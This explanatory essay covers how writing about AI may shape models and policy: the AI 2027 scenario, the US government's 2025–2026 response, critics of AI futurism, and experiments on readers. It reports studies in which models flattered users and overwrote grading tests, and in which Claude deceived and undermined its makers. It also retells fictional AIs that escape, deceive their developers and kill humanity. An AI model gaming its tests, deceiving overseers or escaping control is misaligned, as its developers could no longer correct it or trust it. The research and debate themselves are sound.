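Writing about AI can also affect AI directly, because companies train their models on text that includes science fiction. Amodei suggests that stories of machines rebelling could shape a model's expectations about its own behavior and so make it more likely to rebel. He hopes Claude's constitution will have the opposite effect by giving the model a good character to imitate, as a child might imitate someone in a book.

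He offers this as a hypothesis, but it has some experimental support. In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, but did not show how to cheat. The models flattered users more, and some tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code. Anthropic's usual later training removed the worst behaviour, though subtler effects remained. Amodei describes another laboratory experiment in which Claude deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees after training on material suggesting that the company was evil.

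Researchers outside the large companies have tested the idea from the start of training. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training small language models on varying mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training weakened both effects but did not remove them. These results suggest that writing about AI can change how it behaves, but the researchers used documents written for the purpose and models far smaller than Claude. Neither they nor Hu's group separated the effect of novels and films from that of other writing about AI.

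## AI 2027 and government policy, 2025–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle powerful AI responsibly, and he then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. In April 2025 he and four others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a company that automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. It became the most widely read AI scenario of 2025 and 2026, and about a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

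Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, a blog post that described each year up to 2026. He had meant to continue until AGI but, as he put it, "chickened out". His new co-authors included Eli Lifland, who led the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting platform, and Scott Alexander, whose post about sharing AI research had reached OpenAI's founders in 2016. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explained that the group knew of no good scenario that carried the story through to the end.

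AI 2027 extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and drew on war games and comments from experts. Alexander then rewrote the draft to make it entertaining. The paper describes its forecasts as much less certain after the end of 2026, because from 2027 AI would be speeding up its own development and there was no past trend to extend.

### From coding agents to a committee vote

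To avoid singling out a real company, the authors invented one called OpenBrain. Its story runs as follows:

1. In 2025 companies sell AI agents that bungle everyday tasks, while more specialised agents start to change programming. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes its progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster.
2. In mid-2026 China's leader decides that his country is falling behind. He begins merging the research of Chinese companies around a firm called DeepCent and gives it a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station.
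3. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The safety team finds that it could probably escape, copy itself and hide, so the company keeps it private.
4. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who care most about its skill at hacking. Chinese spies steal it.
5. Agent-3 writes code better than any person. By September Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year's progress on algorithms every week. Its staff find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them.
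6. In October a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China about two months behind.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, governments come to depend on it, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers go back to models whose reasoning they can read, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys. The United States keeps its lead because the president hands the computers of OpenBrain's American rivals to OpenBrain, and because China has far fewer chips. A handful of officials and executives end up with lasting power over everyone else. AI 2027 stresses in a footnote that it does not recommend any of this.

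The pace of events in AI 2027 depends on its "AI R&D progress multiplier." At a multiplier of 1.5, a company learns as much about algorithms in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 estimates accounts for about half of AI progress. Agent-2's multiplier of 3 would therefore only double the overall pace (half of 3 plus half of 1).

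AI 2027 accepts that research gets harder, which is Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion. If human researchers would have exhausted the available improvements in five to ten years, research 100 times as fast would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days. The dispute is therefore partly about how much improvement is left to find, which nobody knows.

### Moving dates

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers. The forecast was that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but that it would probably take longer. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total does not pass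 50 per cent until 2030. *AI 2027* called its story a "best guess" and had the year in its title, so it was partly to blame for the confusion.

Their medians then moved later. Lifland's went to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November, after he corrected errors in the group's model and saw evidence that AI was helping programmers less than he had thought. Late that year Kokotajlo also said that progress was slower than in the scenario. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, complained publicly, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes him as angry at having believed a false forecast. Some newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that they had compared the old most likely year with the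 new medians.

Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and argued that the country was building its whole AI policy around the idea of imminent AGI. The administration's spending and talk of a race fit that description better than its attitude to safety did. That attitude was close to the opposite of what Kokotajlo wanted. Krishnan's complaint is still good evidence that a White House official had followed the dates and thought they mattered.

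The AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and reviewed the first half of 2026 that summer.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's sales reach an annual rate of $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
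| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Coding automation starts to pay off in early 2026 | Largely correct |
| China starts to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Overall they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario's year of explosive change began 21 months after publication and ended after 33. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Giving all fifteen predictions equal weight raises the average to 75 per cent, because seven of them concerned computing power, where the scenario did well. By the summer of 2026 their estimate of the pace was 70 to 90 per cent.

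By then, Kokotajlo's dates had moved closer again. In late July he thought AI had an even chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, according to an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). The scenario also had AI multiplying the speed of AI research by 1.9 by the end of 2026, which is not far from Anthropic's statement that August that AI had probably not yet doubled the speed of its research. Krishnan's complaint therefore looks weaker now than it did in 2025.

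### Readers in Washington

In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

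People who worry about AI risk disagreed about whether Vice-President Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* was a success. Some thought the scenario had failed, because its spies and stolen models had left its most important reader worrying about China. Others were delighted that he had not dismissed a pause outright. American officials had worried about Chinese technology for a decade, and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" had already presented the race with China as a reason to hurry, so Vance did not need *AI 2027* to give him that idea. But he drew a different conclusion from the story's. China refuses to pause in both endings, but in the one where America slows down, America still wins. A reader who doubts that America's lead in chips is large enough for that has no reason to be reassured, and the scenario gives that reader plenty of reasons to fear China.

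The scenario is harder to find in Congress. On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing, transcribed in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, discussed AGI there without mentioning *AI 2027*. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, called that army a form of AGI, and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require such systems to be "aligned with human values". In his opening statement he also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before releasing AGI, and showed a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun.

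One witness came closer to the argument of *AI 2027*. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, said that the United States was in two races. The first was with China, for wealth and military power. The second, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because people might lose control of the result whichever country built it. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Beall also recalled that in 2018 he had watched a speech by Xi Jinping and noticed *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He took it as a clear sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. Beall's worry was sincere, but a book on a shelf is weak evidence that anyone has read it or acted on it.

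### The book and the European scenarios

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that companies cannot choose the goals of the AI they train, so a superintelligence would pursue goals that nobody intended. In their view, it could defeat any resistance, and people would get no second attempt. They wanted every country to stop developing it. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Soares discussed whether the United States and China could agree to a worldwide halt.

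Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in his endorsement that he doubted AI would cause extinction, but that this might be a failure of his imagination. These endorsements show that the book reached people who had held power, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed a decision. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date for the disaster they predict, so their prediction cannot be shown to be late.

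European planners have preferred sets of scenarios. The British Government Office for Science drew up five for the Bletchley summit in 2023, including one in which AI disappoints. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also published five, ranging from a plateau to a rapid takeoff. Such sets suit officials who have to prepare for several outcomes, and governments are unlikely to mistake them for a single forecast. They drew far less attention than *AI 2027*, and nobody can grade them in the same way because they do not predict one course of events.

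### Mythos and the White House

President Trump began dismantling Biden's AI safety policy on his first day in office, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes this speech and reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". That year Sacks and others pressed Congress to block state AI laws. When that effort stalled, Trump signed an executive order against those laws in December, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework that left AI companies largely alone.

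On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large financial firms. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent's concerns persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen talks with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk.

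Vance held a call that month with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reported that he feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants whose local governments could not defend them. By early May officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, said companies should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison alarmed the administration's allies in business, and Wiles soon wrote that innovators, "not bureaucracy", would lead.

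The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes the struggle that followed between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to industry over who should be in charge. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two legal scholars, write that he cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, after a few phone calls. Sacks had left his post but still had influence with Trump. According to a Politico story summarised by Fortune (2026), he warned that voluntary checks would work like a licence and that a later president could make them compulsory.

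| Measure, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Government tests of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Agreed in May; officials later took testing announcements off a government website |
| Approval before release, as for medicines | Hassett suggested it; the White House did not adopt it |
| Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Trump cancelled the signing in May, then signed an order on 2 June |
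| Ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department imposed it on 12 June |

Like Biden's order, the June order sought government access to powerful models before their public release (PPC Land, 2026), but Biden had required companies to share their results, while Trump only invited them to. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the people who wanted faster AI development were still in control.

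The Commerce Department took the harshest measure ten days later, under export law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the department acted because it believed someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic has since released newer versions. The government had shown that it could take a model off the market, but it had no settled procedure for deciding when to do so.

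### Did the scenario matter?

Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, and for almost a year afterwards the administration kept trying to remove rules on AI. It changed course within weeks of Mythos. As with Gagarin's flight in 1961, policy shifted after an event, although the writing had been available for some time.

The testimony also points to Mythos. Ramkumar and colleagues attribute Vance's alarm partly to a White House briefing on the new models and do not mention *AI 2027*. Bessent talked about banks. At a House roundtable nine days after Anthropic's announcement, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that many members worried about Mythos.

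The June order also matched the scenario poorly because it dealt with cybersecurity, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues mainly feared that AI would deceive its makers while automating research. Brad Sherman's amendments that month were closer to their concerns but were only proposals.

Mythos does not fully explain the government's response either. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quotes a source saying officials were already working on a security framework before Anthropic announced the model. The government could also send models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Trump's new name for the safety institute that Biden's administration set up in 2023. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). Writing about AI risk had helped to create that institute and had shaped Anthropic, which had committed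 to testing for dangerous abilities and chose to restrict Mythos. A company without those habits might have sold the model to everyone, and officials might have learned about its abilities from an attack. Older writing therefore probably affected how the warning reached the White House, even if *AI 2027* did not cause the response.

AI 2027 predicted something like this response. In its chapter for February 2027, officials see Agent-2's hacking skills, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The real warning came ten months earlier than the fictional one. This was one of the scenario's better forecasts, and in it governments start to pay attention because of demonstrated abilities rather than anyone's writing.

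### A plan for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the group moved from forecasting to advocacy. It describes what the authors want to happen. The United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez four principles behind the plan:

- **Buy time.** AI research continues at something like its ordinary pace, with a long pause in the mid-2030s at systems that match the best human experts.
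- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private, so that outsiders can check for dangerous work and hidden loyalties.
- **Spread the technology.** More companies and countries catch up with the leaders, and no small group controls the best AI.
- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built since it began.

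The last principle addresses a problem with a simple pause. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go much faster than before. The remedy is hard to imagine in practice, because companies would have to spend enormous sums on buildings that they could have to demolish after a diplomatic quarrel.

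The plan also addresses Vance's doubt about China. It estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese laboratories depend so much on American advances that slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is wrong about that dependence, Vance's worry still stands.

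Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs, with a public dividend supporting everyone else. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

The AI Futures Project defends writing such detailed stories as a way to test policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. It argues that anyone who proposes a policy should write out what would happen if governments adopted it. Someone proposing to "pause when AI becomes dangerous", for example, would have to say who declares the danger, what rival laboratories have by then, and why they would obey. In a discussion on its blog, the group added that a plan is weaker, though not fatally flawed, if it works only when a major government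 or company acts against its own incentives.

One reader answered that President Trump's tariffs already showed how little incentives explain. Another argued that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will comply, so a story can make an impossible arrangement look workable. That objection applies to Plan A, which needs a president willing to make the deal in 2028 or 2029. But the objector could see the assumption only because the authors had written the story down, which is roughly what they say scenarios are for.

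They told readers in the same discussion that they do talk to officials of both parties, but that influencing powerful people comes third, after getting the ideas right and explaining them clearly. In *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Axios asked Kokotajlo about the plan's prospects, given a deadlocked Congress and a White House that had only just come round to AI safety. He said it was still good to recommend the right thing, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

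## Whether AI futurism distracts or misleads: the critics and the experiments

Kokotajlo expected that his audience would probably not listen, but critics of AI futurism worry that it influences powerful people too much. They say it draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now, presents one future as fixed, helps the companies that build AI, and ties governments to dates that may slip. Researchers have tested parts of the first of these claims in experiments, but most of the dispute still rests on argument and examples.

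### Attention and money

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AI carries long-term risks, but object to a common way of ranking them. Under this method, a 1 per cent chance of saving all future generations is multiplied by trillions of possible lives, and the result exceeds anything the same action could do for people alive today. This reasoning always puts extinction first, so Loi and colleagues doubt that work on present and distant harms can complement each other. They also think the method overlooks slower routes to catastrophe. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a real danger.

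Their evidence about money is less convincing. They point out that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. But the foundation's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if it had not funded AI safety, it probably would not have given the money to groups that study biased algorithms.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered an earlier version of the charge. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price appealed to the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Nobody can wait for evidence of a disaster that would happen only once. The principle applies even without counting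 future generations, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths.

Loi and colleagues would question the basis for the one-in-a-thousand figure. They call such numbers false precision because they are opinions about something that has never happened. The surveys partly support this criticism. Researchers' median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. These figures are too unstable for fine calculations. But to apply Price's principle, people need only decide whether the chance is negligible, and most of the researchers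 evidently thought it was not.

### One future among many

O'Sullivan argues that the vocabulary of superintelligence settles questions in advance. Asking how to "align" a superintelligence assumes that it will exist and that the problem is technical rather than political. Loi and colleagues similarly complain that governments treat AGI as a condition they must adapt to rather than an outcome they could promote or avoid. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) gives the example of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who responded to the 2023 extinction statement by presenting it as the shared view of experts, although AI researchers were deeply divided.

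Vague promises also survive failure better than precise ones. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts broad technologies with narrowly defined ones such as insulin, which recover less easily from disappointing results. Supporters of AGI can respond to a disappointment by changing what they mean by the term.

This charge fits chief executives well, since Altman and Amodei write as though nobody could stop AI. It is less true of many people who fear AI, because they warn about what will happen unless people act, which implies that people have a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want a worldwide halt, and *AI 2040* describes how governments could delay superintelligence.

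Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all the main camps describe AI's path as predetermined, including critics who think its harms are too deeply rooted for reform to work. But by their own reading, two of the three cases suggest otherwise. Yudkowsky's institute calls for an international "off switch", and the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group of critical scholars, says that people can refuse harmful systems. Only the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen treats more technology as the sole way forward. The criticism applies better to *AI 2027*, since superintelligence arrives in both of its endings.

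### Who gains

O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's guardians, and so justify huge investments and light regulation. Loi and colleagues add that the warning costs companies nothing in the short term, whereas rules against manipulating users' emotions would cost them money now. Companies keep making profits if AI stays under control, they argue, and losing control would leave nobody to care about profits.

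O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over his lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company had only ever cared about profit, but the episode supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI's charitable mission could not restrain the company once its staff and main investor opposed the board. It does not show that the founders invented the mission to make money, and their private emails from 2015 suggest that they believed in it.

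*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step is that such talk caused the surge of investment, but the paper argues that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. Another is that the talk turns attention away from present harms, but the paper argues that companies often discuss those harms because they threaten their brands. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract people from current problems.

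Investors' behaviour is also evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe are a coordinated industry strategy. If such warnings served the whole industry, Andreessen's firm would have had little reason to fund a campaign against California's safety bill. Warnings could still help some companies at the expense of others. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that safety rules make it harder for new firms to compete with the established firms that ask for those rules.

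### When the date passes

Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, argues that a failed forecast of superintelligence will harm more than the forecasters' reputations, because governments are reorganising society before the predicted date. By then, he writes, they will have moved money out of clean energy and education and dismantled climate monitoring. Donovan, a former White House science official, has long supported fusion energy, where he has seen easy promises draw money away from hard engineering problems.

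Lindsay, who studies security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He worried about finance, and thought a sudden retreat from AI could cause a crisis "more problematic for global security than any intelligence explosion".

Some of the scepticism behind these arguments is out of date. Donovan described the models as "bad at math", but AI had already reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had expected. Experts still disagreed widely about how far such progress would go. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 per cent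 or less.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that the returns on AI research were shrinking. Annual spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU is scored out of 100 and the best models were already close to the top, so their gains had to shrink. El Louadi also wrote that human researchers had made every major advance, but by August 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research. He is still right that nobody has observed a runaway intelligence explosion.

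Some critics now accept parts of the scenarios. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies, complains in *Big AI to humanity* that stories of rogue AI mostly express fear and do not help anyone find realistic policies. Butterick still finds it plausible that an AI could hack its way out of a restricted system, and says this is already happening.

Forecasts can be wrong in either direction. *AI 2027* described somewhat faster progress than occurred, but a government that had trusted the sceptics of 2025 would have been poorly prepared for Mythos. This is a better answer to Lindsay's probabilities than to Donovan's argument, because faster progress in mathematics does not replace a climate-monitoring network. But Donovan offers no evidence that officials made those cuts because they expected superintelligence, and some of them had other reasons to want less climate research.

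Lindsay's financial warning does not depend on AI stalling either. On 5 November 2026 technology shares had their worst day in a year. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on data-centre construction, all of which could be problems even if the models kept improving.

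### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test of the distraction charge. It describes three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

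| Rating | Effect of catastrophe headlines, first measurement | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

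The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42 points, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

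This is good evidence against a simple form of the charge, but the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they could not show the effect of years of such coverage. Respondents could also rate every danger highly at once, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

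Fiction may affect opinion less than its critics or admirers assume. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films such as *The Terminator*. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, who described their study in Good Authority, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They used the phrase "killer robots" in only some versions of the questions. They also asked half the sample which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then asked about the weapons, and reversed the order for the other half. Neither the phrase nor the order affected opinion in the sample as a whole.

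Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when they were asked about the films first. They could randomise the order of the questions but not people's viewing habits, so the link may arise because people who already distrust machines watch more of these films.

Other kinds of fiction can affect political attitudes. Three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. *VET* (Morris, 2026) warns that stories of AI doom could inspire attacks on people who work on AI, and cites an attack on Altman's home in early 2026. One attack cannot show how often this happens, but surveys about policy would miss this kind of harm.

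Researchers have also begun to test persuasive writing and talks. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave in surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

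The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the book's author co-wrote the study. The difference between newcomers and experts would fit MacKenzie's "certainty trough", but it rests on very few people.

Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win mass support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction probably affects the public less than critics fear or campaigners hope, whether by distracting people or by moving them to demand action.

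In an October 2026 experiment, participants wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *The As-If Machine*). Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, they felt the risks were closer to them, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. Support for satellite security rose by 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 75th percentile. Support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could have been chance. A story can therefore make a risk feel closer without changing what people want the government to do about it.

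Few studies measure behaviour. One exception, from outside AI, is *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023). In its experiment with about 6,000 participants, watching a short fictional film about climate campaigners raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19 per cent. However, the film showed campaigning succeed, and most AI scenarios don't offer readers a role like the campaigners'.

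### Experiments on officials

The evidence about policymakers is thinner. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information raised it by 28 per cent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The stories were about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Officials responded equally to economic and ethical themes, which suggests that stories about present harms can compete for their attention.

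Engagement, however, meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, and legislators can do both without voting differently. None of the stories was about extinction. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) addresses a different question, how AI becomes a partisan issue, through a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

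No experiment has randomly exposed officials to a scenario like *AI 2027* and then followed their budgets or bills, and it is hard to see how one could. A law needs a sponsor, a majority and money, so a small group of committed readers in influential offices may matter more than a slight shift in public opinion. Sherman's clause about superhuman AI passed in 2003 with hardly any public interest in the subject. Surveys of the public therefore do not establish whether such scenarios affect policy.

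### Capability and the pace of change

On 10 November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who had often criticised AI futurism, set out a position between the futurists and their opponents in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by its abilities. They accuse AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics of assuming that superintelligence would remove these limits. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

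Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An executive may predict that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. The researchers think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Their disagreement with Amodei, whose essay they cite, is narrower than it sounds. He also listed trials and slow institutions as obstacles, but still expected biology to move ten times faster.

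Their approach partly answers Donovan, since better drug trials and stronger defences would be useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or never. They want governments to rely less on making AI models safe and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

Their expectation that institutions will set the pace is also a forecast, and it could be wrong if AI learns to do the research and management that now slow it down. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's success on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.
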